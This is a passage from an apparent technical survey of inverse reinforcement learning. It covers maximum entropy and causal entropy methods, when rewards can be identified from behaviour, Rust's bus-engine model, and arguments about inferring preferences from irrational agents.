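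On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, the maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.79 per cent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 77.30 per cent for the action-level model. Maximum margin planning had a lower share than either. Maximum entropy also gave the actual routes a higher average log-probability (−6.85) than the action-level model did (−7.91).

### A sure payment and a gamble

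So far every action has had a certain outcome. For worlds with chance events, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the weight of each path by the probability of those events:

$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" weights each path by the exponential of its reward times the probability of its transitions, and describes this as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. In other cases it can be far off. For example, if one option gives a reward of 2 for certain and another gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, both are worth 2 on average. But the sure option has a weight of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the gamble has a weight of $\tfrac12(e^0 + e^4)$, about 27.8, so the model predicts that the gamble will be chosen 79 per cent of the time.

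The gamble looks better because the formula applies the exponential to each outcome before averaging, so a large win dominates the average. The model also gives "gamble and win" a probability of 78 per cent, although an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the formula to an agent that can guarantee itself good luck in return for a fixed deduction from its reward, here $\ln 2$. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to a goal worth 1 or to a disaster worth −100, while a longer route always reaches the goal. The formula predicts that an agent with a low enough discount factor takes the shortcut.

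The error also distorts what the observer learns. Suppose the only feature is money, and the demonstrator repeatedly chooses between the sure 2 and the gamble. It receives 2 on average whatever it chooses. The 2008 formula produces an average of 2 only when the weight on money is zero, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator does not care about money. But the choices are no evidence either way, because both options have the same expected payment.

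Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rigorously derived the 2008 formula. Of all path distributions that match the feature totals, the formula gives the one closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the environment's own transition probabilities. This explains the gambling, because the derivation allows distributions that no policy could produce, so the formula can match a high total by changing the transition probabilities as well as the actions. Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published forward and backward passes only approximate the visit probabilities that learning needs, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact version recovered rewards better in experiments.

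### Maximum causal entropy

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues changed what the entropy covers. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of two parts, one for the agent's choices and one for chance events. Maximising the sum favours actions simply because their outcomes are uncertain. Even with the odds of the gamble fixed at their true values, the sum is highest when the agent gambles two times in three. Causal entropy keeps only the first part:

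$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term measures the unpredictability of one action, given the states and actions up to that moment. "Causal" here means that the agent cannot use information about future events.

Maximising this quantity while matching the feature totals leads to a softened form of ordinary planning. With a discount factor, as Gleave and Toyer write it, the equations are

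$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

This recursion computes $V$ as the logarithm of a sum, whereas ordinary planning would take the largest Q-value. For the gamble, it averages the payments before applying any exponential, so both options have a Q-value of 2 and the agent picks each half the time. On the three roads, the branch that later splits has a value $\ln 2$ higher than route 3, because two routes continue from it. The driver therefore takes that branch two thirds of the time, and each route again has a probability of one third. When actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, the 2008 and 2010 models are identical.

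Learning follows the same loop as before, solving the softened planning problem for the current weights, computing the expected feature totals, and adjusting the weights to bring those totals closer to the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer show that this is also maximum likelihood estimation, which allows people to replace the linear reward with a neural network. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

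Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy model has the lowest worst-case expected loss of all predictors. A predictor gives a probability for each action before seeing it, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that occurred. The worst case is the demonstrator that produces the highest expected loss among all those whose feature totals match the recorded ones.

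In the two-choice example, a predictor that gives A a probability of 3/4 each time has an expected loss of $-1.5\ln\tfrac34 - 0.5\ln\tfrac14$, about 1.12, against every demonstrator that averages 1.5 visits to A, whether the demonstrator keeps to one room, always starts with A or chooses afresh each time. A predictor that assumed the demonstrator always kept to one room would have a lower loss if that were true, but an infinite loss the first time the demonstrator switched. The guarantee does not apply to the 2008 treatment of chance. It also covers only predictions of behaviour, so a model can satisfy it without recovering the demonstrator's reward.

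Ziebart and colleagues tested how useful the learned costs were in a helicopter simulator. They generated five demonstration flights of 100 steps each with a noisy hovering controller. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes flights with those feature totals optimal. The best controller under the maximum causal entropy costs did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. Ziebart and colleagues state that it always does at least as well when costs are quadratic, as they were here.

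### Tasks that reveal their costs

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, changed the class of tasks instead of the rule for choosing a distribution. In their tasks, the state moves by itself according to known passive dynamics $p(s'\mid s)$, the way a pendulum swings without a motor. The agent can impose any other probabilities $\pi(s'\mid s)$ on the next state, as long as the passive dynamics allow that state. It pays a control cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $p$, plus a cost $q(s)$ for being in state $s$. If $v(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from $s$, the optimal behaviour is

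$$\pi(s'\mid s) = \frac{p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}}{\sum_{u} p(u\mid s)\,e^{-v(u)}},$$

and, for a task that ends at a goal, the state cost follows directly from $v$:

$$q(s) = v(s) + \log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}.$$

An observer can work out the differences in $v$ from how the agent changes the passive probabilities, and then calculate $q$. Suppose the two-room agent would drift into either room with equal probability, but goes to A three times in four. The ratio of 3 to 1 means that $v$ is $\ln 3$ higher in B, and so is $q$, because the agent faces the same options from both rooms. If the task never ends, the general level of the costs remains unknown. If it ends at a goal of known cost, the observer can work out the level too, because the agent makes more effort to finish when each step has a higher cost.

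Dvijotham and Todorov say that the policy uniquely determines the costs and values in these tasks. This holds because the modeller assumes that state costs do not depend on the action and that the control cost and its scale are known. They expected the objection that this is a different problem, and replied that their formulation suits many physical systems and can approximate ordinary MDPs. In grid tests with ordinary actions, the approximation produced policies that cost 6 per cent more than the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3 per cent more on the largest.

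They also identified the decision problem that the 2008 method had been solving. Its path probabilities are those of an optimal agent whose passive dynamics make every possible next state equally likely. That assumption is awkward for a pendulum or a walking body, which does not drift at random. Their fastest algorithm, OptV, estimates $v$ first and calculates the costs afterwards, so it never solves a planning problem. On the grid it gave the same result as the 2008 method about 20 times faster.

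### The reward behind a random policy

Maximum entropy selects one distribution over behaviour, but it may not select one reward. In an earlier extended abstract, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their method "removes the ambiguity about reward functions", and then that its performance guarantee holds "even when that exact reward function is unrecoverable". Snoswell and colleagues similarly say the method gives a unique set of reward weights. The weights are unique only if no combination of features has the same total on every path. In the two-choice example, visits to A and B always add up to 2, so raising both weights by the same amount leaves the path probabilities unchanged.

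In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains undetermined when the reward may depend on the state and action. Their demonstrator maximises its discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its actions, where a larger $\lambda$ means more random behaviour. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the demonstrator of the 2010 recursion. Its policy is $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

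$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s).$$

Moving the reward to one side gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,E[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

The observer knows $\pi$ but has no information about $v$, and every choice of $v$ gives a reward that produces $\pi$. If $r$ is defined from any $v$ by the last equation, the Q-value of each action is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. Because the action probabilities add up to 1, the softened maximum of these Q-values is $v(s)$, so the demonstrator with this reward has the value function $v$ and the policy $\pi$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free, the same as the number of values of $v$.

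If a demonstrator is strictly optimal, the penalty for an action it never takes could be any size. The random demonstrator sometimes takes every action, and how often it takes each one determines that action's penalty, $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The only remaining ambiguity in the reward is the term in $v$, which is potential shaping.

Suppose the two-room demonstrator goes to A three times in four from either room, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. Three choices of $v$ give three rewards, all of which produce this behaviour exactly:

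| $v(A)$, $v(B)$ | In A: go to A | In A: go to B | In B: go to A | In B: go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 2.20, 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0, 4 | −0.29 | −3.39 | 3.71 | 0.61 |

The first reward function rewards the agent for heading to A, whichever room it is in. The second rewards it for being in A, whatever it does there. Under the third, every reward in B is positive and every reward in A is negative.

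Economists knew of this ambiguity much earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economic counterpart of IRL with random choices. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state beforehand. If going to B is worth zero from both rooms, going to A must be worth $\ln 3$, which is the first reward in the table plus a constant. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends only on the state, which selects the second reward plus a constant. Either rule gives a definite answer, but researchers cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right.

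Cao and colleagues show that the state-only rule can fail when states fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed order. Suppose day states always lead to night states and night states to day states, with a discount factor of 1/2. Adding 1 to every day reward and subtracting 2 from every night reward changes no decision, because the 2 lost the next night is discounted to 1, which cancels the 1 gained by day. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, the rule determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the states do not separate in this way.

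### What a second environment adds

The free function $v$ mixes up rewards now with rewards later. A second discount factor or a sufficiently different environment helps, as Cao and colleagues proved, because it separates the two. The three rewards above make different predictions as soon as something changes. These are the probabilities that the demonstrator in the two-room world goes to A:

| Reward | As observed | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Doors fail 1 time in 10 | Doors fail 1 time in 100 |
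|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes heading for A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75.0% |
| Likes being in A | 75% | 88% | 71% | 74.6% |
| Positive only in B | 75% | 38% | 82% | 75.7% |

When a door fails, the agent ends up in the room it did not choose. An experimenter cannot change how patient someone is, but can get the same effect as lowering the discount factor by adding a fixed chance that each step is the last, provided no reward follows the end.

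The last column shows why a theorem that assumes perfect knowledge of the policies may be of little use in practice. Doors that fail one time in 100 are enough to identify the reward in principle, but telling 74.6 per cent from 75 per cent takes tens of thousands of observed choices. Cao and colleagues suggest checking whether small errors in the estimated policies would cause large errors in the reward. This depends on how different the environments are.

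They give the condition for "sufficiently different" environments in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Both demonstrators' formulas must give the same reward, which produces one linear equation for each state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. For $|S|$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

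$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

The matrix $T^i_a$ contains the transition probabilities of action $a$ for demonstrator $i$, and the rank is the number of independent equations. The rank can be at most $2|S| - 1$, one less than the number of unknowns, because behaviour does not determine the constant. If the demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to whether the actions have sufficiently varied effects, which is also the test for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator.

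Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators there are. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot influence. An agent that enjoys sunshine behaves like one that does not, even if the demonstrators live in different climates. Rolland and colleagues prove that no set of demonstrators is enough to identify an arbitrary reward in such a world. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example in which every action leads to a random state. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but the demonstrator chooses at random, just as it would if all the states were worth the same.

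An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in another environment may not need the full reward. For example, an agent's liking for sunshine won't affect its behaviour there if it still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a third environment. They also show that restricting the reward to a few known features makes it easier to identify. If no combination of those features is constant, the observer can recover the level of the reward, but only because the choice of features has already ruled out adding a constant.

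An observer who does not know $\lambda$ cannot recover the scale of the reward by adding a second environment, because doubling both the reward and $\lambda$ leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, just as doubling the reward and halving $\alpha$ did in the Bayesian model. Cao and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is known.

### Tasks with a known end

A fixed deadline can substitute for a second environment. Nothing follows the last choice, so the demonstrator's probabilities there depend only on the actions' immediate rewards. One choice earlier, they also depend on what comes next, and comparing the probabilities at the two choices separates the parts that $v$ combines. At the last choice, the demonstrator would go to A 75 per cent of the time under the first reward in the tables, 50 per cent under the second and 96 per cent under the third.

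*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses this case for deterministic environments where the demonstrator always starts in the same state. It calls a model weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of every path, up to a shared constant. Maximum entropy models in these environments are always weakly identifiable, because the ratio of two paths' probabilities determines the difference in their rewards. A model is strongly identifiable if behaviour also determines the reward of each action in each state, up to a constant. This requires paths varied enough to separate the total rewards into the rewards of individual actions in each state.

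For example, if every path through a building passes through the lobby once and the lift once, an observer can learn what the two are worth together but not separately. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to worlds with chance events and a known final reward. If the demonstrator can stay in its starting state and can reach every state from there within $d$ steps, and each action has only one possible outcome, observing a task of $d+1$ steps or more is enough to remove the ambiguity. This requires the reward to stay the same throughout the task. If it may change with time, its values at each step can be chosen separately and the ambiguity returns.

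The way a program handles the end of a task can also introduce errors. Gleave and Toyer report that many programs assign the final state a value of zero, while some neural networks can produce only positive rewards before it. An agent trained on such rewards tries to survive as long as possible, whatever the demonstrations contained. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce competent-looking behaviour. In the two-room world with an exit, the same design would make the apprentice stay even if the demonstrator disliked both rooms. Gleave and Toyer recommend learning a reward for the final state or comparing algorithms only on tasks of fixed length.

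### Living with partial identification

Gleave and Toyer prove that potential shaping changes neither the softened policy nor the optimal one, so the ambiguity in $v$ again does not matter for planning only in the demonstrator's environment. Skalse and colleagues also analyse data from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. These comparisons can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, but they require more effort from the people who make them.

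Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2026 that the same limit applies when states and actions are continuous and the task has a fixed number of steps. Behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in states the demonstrator has zero probability of reaching. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the set consistent with the behaviour, and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data. If the demonstrator's own reward is a different member of that set, more data brings the estimate closer to the selected reward rather than the demonstrator's.

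*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that in route choice, the application that motivated the 2008 paper, a reward can reflect anything the model leaves out, including the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A driver who avoids a bridge because a radio report wrongly said it was closed looks like one who dislikes bridges. Maximum entropy would match the driver's routes but treat the mistaken belief as a penalty for crossing the bridge. Recommendations based on that penalty would keep sending people the long way round even after the driver had learned that the bridge was open.

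*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a two-player game in which a follower responds, with some randomness, to a leader's policy. It looks for any reward that predicts approximately the same responses as the true one, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, because in some games no choice of the leader's policy makes the prediction error arbitrarily small.

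## Nuisance or claim about the demonstrator

If a driver avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed, a reward function learned from their routes may include a penalty for crossing it. That penalty is adequate if it is only used to make a route planner imitate the driver, and is a mistake only if someone interprets it as the driver's preference.

Methods for resolving reward ambiguity divide in the same way. A method treats the ambiguity as a nuisance if its rule for choosing among the possible rewards serves the learner's convenience, for example by giving a single answer or keeping the computation short. It makes a claim about the demonstrator if the rule could be false of that agent. In the two-room world, maximum margin planning returned (1.5, −1.5) because these were the smallest weights that gave the required margin. Nothing learned about the demonstrator would show that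 small weights were the wrong choice. But "it prefers A by ln 3 and otherwise chooses at random" describes the demonstrator and could be false, since the real demonstrator might go to A out of habit.

Three questions help to tell a convenience from a claim:

- Would facts about the agent change the rule? A modeller who learns that a taxi driver is new to the city should expect more wrong turns, and a rule that describes the driver should change accordingly.
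- Does the method report what remains uncertain? If it picks one reward for convenience, the others are still as good as before, but someone who sees only the chosen one cannot know that.
- Could held-out behaviour refute the rule? Held-out behaviour means recordings from the same environment that the method did not use for fitting. A refutable method has to give some behaviour a low probability. Ziebart and colleagues point out that maximum margin planning predicts routes but gives no probability for them, so a driver who goes another way lowers its score without contradicting it.

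| Method | What breaks the tie | Would facts about the agent change it? | Is the remaining uncertainty about the reward reported? | Could held-out behaviour refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: Ng and Russell | Widest summed gap, small rewards | No | No | No |
| 2001: Chajewska and colleagues | Prior over utilities | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2004: Abbeel and Ng | Nothing; any matching policy will do | No | No | No |
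| 2006: maximum margin planning | Smallest weights that give the margin | Only through an optional initial guess | No | No |
| 2007: Ramachandran and Amir | Prior and softmax rule | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2007: Neu and Szepesvári | Where the search starts | No | No | No |
| 2008: Syed and Schapire, and the linear programme | Worst reward that the signs allow | Only the signs | No | No |
| 2008: Ziebart and colleagues | Highest entropy over paths | No | No | Yes |
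| 2009: LEARCH | Regression method and stopping time | No | No | No |
| 2009: Choi and Kim | Widest margin, with hidden states | No | No | No |
| 2009: Lopes and colleagues | Prior and softmax rule | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 2010: maximum causal entropy | Highest entropy over choices | No | No | Yes |
| 2010: Dvijotham and Todorov | Known passive dynamics and control cost | Yes | No | Yes |

The Bayesian methods are marked "partly" in the last column because behaviour can be evidence against the softmax rule but not against everything in the prior. Nothing the demonstrator does in the two rooms is evidence for or against what the prior assumes about $x + y$.

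Even the softmax rule can be refuted only in combination with the modeller's other assumptions. If each room has a single reward, the rule implies that the demonstrator heads for A equally often from both rooms, because both offer the same choice. Heading for A nine times in ten from A but six times in ten from B would contradict that prediction. But if the reward can also depend on the action, a bonus for staying put explains the difference, so the behaviour no longer contradicts the rule.

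### Rules with two readings

The Laplace prior is hard to classify because the same formula can express a belief about the demonstrator's rewards or act as a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the answer simple. Ramachandran and Amir recommend it as a belief, arguing that in many real problems most states have negligible rewards. That could be false of a particular agent, such as a driver who cares a little about everything.

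Ng and Russell's version of the penalty looks more like a regulariser than a prior. An observer chooses a prior before seeing any behaviour, but Ng and Russell set the penalty just below the point where the recovered reward becomes zero everywhere, and that point depends on the demonstrator's policy. Their programme also tends to return rewards of exactly zero in many states. Someone who believed a Laplace prior would give an exact zero no probability, because the distribution is continuous. The zeros appear only because the programme returns a single best reward, and an average over the posterior would almost never contain an exact zero.

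The softmax rule entered the field for mixed reasons too. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its reward and is not, for instance, exploring at random. They choose the exponential form because it satisfies their assumptions and is "easy to reason with". Neu and Szepesvári use the same formula for convenience, not because of any fact about the expert. It makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, and they add that strictly random policies force a unique solution when the expert's own policy is deterministic.

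Entropy is harder still to classify. In Jaynes's use of the maximum entropy principle, a spread-out distribution represents what the observer does not know. Ziebart and colleagues adopt this reading when they describe their distribution as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". But the same distribution also describes an agent that chooses paths at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the path's reward.

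The two readings treat new evidence differently. Under the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator that makes two choices and averages 1.5 visits to A changes rooms between the two choices in 37.5 per cent of recordings. Suppose ten new recordings contain no change, which has a probability of just under 1 per cent under the model. On the ignorance reading, the observer has learned a new fact, adds a feature that counts changes of room, and refits the model. On the noise reading, the model's claim that the agent makes each choice independently was wrong.

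The readings also give the weights different meanings. If the distribution expresses ignorance, the gap of $\ln 3$ between the rooms is only the multiplier that makes the model's averages match the observed ones. It measures a preference only if the demonstrator follows the rule. Ziebart and colleagues need the second reading because recommending routes from the learned weights relies on a claim about drivers. They assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, and they convert the weights into seconds of driving. For example, each extra road segment counts as 1.4 seconds on top of the time it takes to drive.

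Abbeel and Ng's method can do without the claim about the demonstrator. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on controlling AI, redescribes the algorithm as a contest between two programs. One learns a classifier that separates the human's behaviour from every policy found so far, and the other looks for a policy that the classifier mistakes for the human's. The classifier is what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function.

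Its example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the learning program cannot do. The classifier may then learn the rule "anyone who collects a star is human". A program trained on that rule tries to collect stars it cannot reach and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by assuming that the learner can optimise any reward in the class. The weight on stars correctly distinguishes the two players but may badly misrepresent what the human values.

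The remedy in Arbital's essay fits the classifier reading. The human inspects the rule, stops collecting stars and plays again, so that the next classifier has to rely on something else. Someone who wanted to know what the player likes would not ask the player to change. The classifier reading also makes sense of why Abbeel and Ng's program gave weight to the right lane when it learned from a driver whose instructions mentioned no lane. The driver spent a lot of time in that lane, so it helped to identify the driver.

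### An optimiser who sees more than the analyst

Economists faced the same choice earlier and mostly treated the estimated reward as a claim about the demonstrator. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust had about ten years of records and fitted a model of these decisions to 104 of the newer buses, with 8,156 monthly observations. The unknown reward consists of the cost of a replacement and the cost of running an engine, which rises with its mileage.

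If mileage were all that mattered, the optimal policy would replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Read strictly, the data would therefore rule out the model, just as a single visit to B rules out a preference for A in the two-room world.

The usual remedy is to add random error to the optimal decision. Rust calls this internally inconsistent, because it assumes that Zurcher solves the planning problem and then departs from the solution at random. Instead, Rust treats the error as a part of the state that Zurcher sees but the statistician does not. For example, a component may have failed, or a driver may have reported that a bus was running smoothly. The service bays may be full, or the shop may have spare rebuilt engines. In this model, Zurcher takes all this into account and always makes the optimal decision.

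With a particular bell-shaped distribution for these hidden factors, the probability of decision $i$ at mileage $x$ is

$$P(i\mid x) = \frac{e^{u(x,i)+\gamma EV(x,i)}}{\sum_j e^{u(x,j)+\gamma EV(x,j)}},$$

where $u$ is the immediate reward and $EV$ is the expected value of the months that follow. This is the formula for maximum causal entropy, 23 years earlier. Behaviour cannot distinguish an agent that errs at random from one that responds perfectly to things the analyst cannot see.

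The distinction matters in apprenticeship learning. A program that always replaced engines at the best mileage would save money if Zurcher's departures from the average rule were mistakes. It would do worse if they reflected worn parts and empty service bays, because it would ignore that information.

Facts about Zurcher and the garage affect Rust's model. Rust argues that Zurcher, with more than 20 years in bus maintenance, has had time to learn and good reasons to decide well. Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward, so Rust takes it from the company's accounts, in which an average replacement costs \$8,062. A referee objected that a shortage of service bays would delay several buses at once, whereas the model treats each bus separately. Rust accepted the point but thought the effect was minor.

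Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing a discount factor of 0.9999 with one of 0, under which only the current month counts. These are the log-likelihoods of the replacement decisions, where higher is better:

| Assumed shape of running costs | $\gamma = 0.9999$ | $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in mileage | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Square root | −299.31 | −302.70 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
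| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any shape | −261.64 | −261.64 |

With linear costs, a model in which Zurcher looks ahead fits much better than one in which he is short-sighted. If he were short-sighted, a gap in fit at least this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 10,000. Rust's table lists the p-value as 0.0035, but the test statistic of 12.78 implies about 0.0004. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) repeated the tests after correcting discrepancies in the data and got essentially the same p-values.

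The forward-looking model's advantage over the short-sighted one disappears with cubic costs, and the two fit equally well if costs can have any shape. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depends on the simple cost curve, which Rust preferred partly because it agreed with prior knowledge of the problem. The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor. With linear costs, running costs must rise about 27 times as steeply with mileage in the short-sighted model as in the forward-looking one, because the short-sighted model leaves out the future savings from a new engine.

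Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, explain the last row of the table. They show that if the analyst puts no restriction on the shape of the reward, unlimited data on choices determine a single set of rewards only after the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden factors, and the present and future value of one reference option. Fixing any of these differently gives a different set of rewards that fits the data equally well. In particular, a model in which people ignore the future can reproduce whatever a model with foresight predicts.

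Suppose the two-room demonstrator goes to A three times in four from A and half the time from B, and that going to B has zero reward. If the demonstrator ignores the future, the reward for going to A is 1.10 from A and 0 from B. If its discount factor is 1/2, those rewards are 0.75 and −0.35. Its behavior in B could therefore mean that it ignores the future and is indifferent between the two moves, or that it dislikes going to A but does so half the time for the sake of being there later.

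The data can still answer narrower questions. Magnac and Thesmar show that once the analyst has fixed the discount factor and the distribution of hidden factors, the data determine how much better it is to take an option now and the reference option next than to take the reference option twice. This holds without any assumption about the reference option's value. They also show that further restrictions let the data determine more, and that an analyst can test some of these restrictions. By the three questions above, this is the fullest treatment of ambiguity as a claim about the demonstrator, because the assumptions are about people, the proof shows what remains unknown, and some of the assumptions are testable.

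### Claims about the observer

In cognitive science, similar models describe the person watching. People readily infer others' goals and beliefs from their actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that observers do this by using Bayes' theorem to invert a rough theory of how agents plan. The theory is that agents plan approximately rationally to achieve their goals, given their beliefs about the world.

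This kind of model predicts people's judgements. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested several versions in two experiments. In one, people judged an agent's goal while the action was still under way, and in the other they made judgements in retrospect. The versions differ in their assumptions about goals and plans, so people's judgements can fit one version better than another.

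A good fit here would show only that people expect others to be approximately rational, not that they are. For example, a model with changing goals would fit an observer who always took a detour as a sign of a changed goal, even if the walker had got lost. The softmax rule can therefore describe what the observer assumes without describing how the demonstrator acts. This possibility does not arise when the observer is an algorithm whose designer chose the rule.

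### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

In all these models, the observer fixes how the agent turns its reward into behaviour and then infers the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer both the reward and how the agent acts on it. They represent how the agent acts on its reward by a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

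Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy $\pi$ some planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. An adaptation of an earlier theorem also shows that, whatever a program does on the agent's behalf, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

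The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and show that several absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. For the demonstrator that always goes to A, they are:

- a planner that always goes to A, and a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for going to A and 0 otherwise
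- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for going to A and 0 otherwise

Any compatible pair is enough to compute the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to that description, so it is close to the minimum length.

A second result does not depend on absurd planners. Reversing the sign of the reward in any sensible planner-reward pair, and having the planner reverse it again before planning, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot be used to distinguish an agent that wants to be in A from one that hates A and consistently acts against its own wishes.

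The case against simplicity is weaker in its claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann need this claim to show that a preference for simplicity would actually pick an absurd pair, but they present it as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human irrationality has a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such facts. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their earlier selves.

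Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations, such as choosing the largest of several numbers or changing a sign, are short to write. That seems a fair assumption, because an observer who needed a specially built language to get the right answer would have built that answer into the language.

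Asking the agent what it wants does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because the policy covers everything the agent does, including its answers. A planner that reverses every wish could also reverse what the agent says. To learn from the answers, the observer has to assume that people mostly say what they mean.

Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers specific biases, such as short-sightedness, together with preferences. They also describe a method they call promising, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Both approaches begin with an assumption about what irrationality looks like, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. They call such starting points normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough, with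 data supplying the rest. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and experiments like those of Baker and colleagues are one way to identify them.

The result explains where the methods of 1998 to 2010 got their information more than it refutes them. Each assumed, before using any behavioural data, that the demonstrator's planner was optimal or noisily optimal, and so ruled out habitual and perverse demonstrators.

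### What a wrong assumption costs

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the assumed planner can differ from the real one before the inferred reward goes wrong. They focus mainly on learning what someone wants, rather than on imitation. People do not behave exactly as any of the standard models assume, and researchers have found detectable differences between recorded human behavior and data generated from those models.

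The answer depends on what the observer needs from the reward. If the reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the softmax model tolerates any demonstrator that takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. A demonstrator that picks the best of three rooms 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent meets this condition, so the observer correctly infers which room is best. But the observer also infers that the other two are equally good, even if one is almost as good as the best and the other is terrible. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of $\alpha$, the confidence parameter. Maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy, and strict optimality tolerates no error under either requirement.

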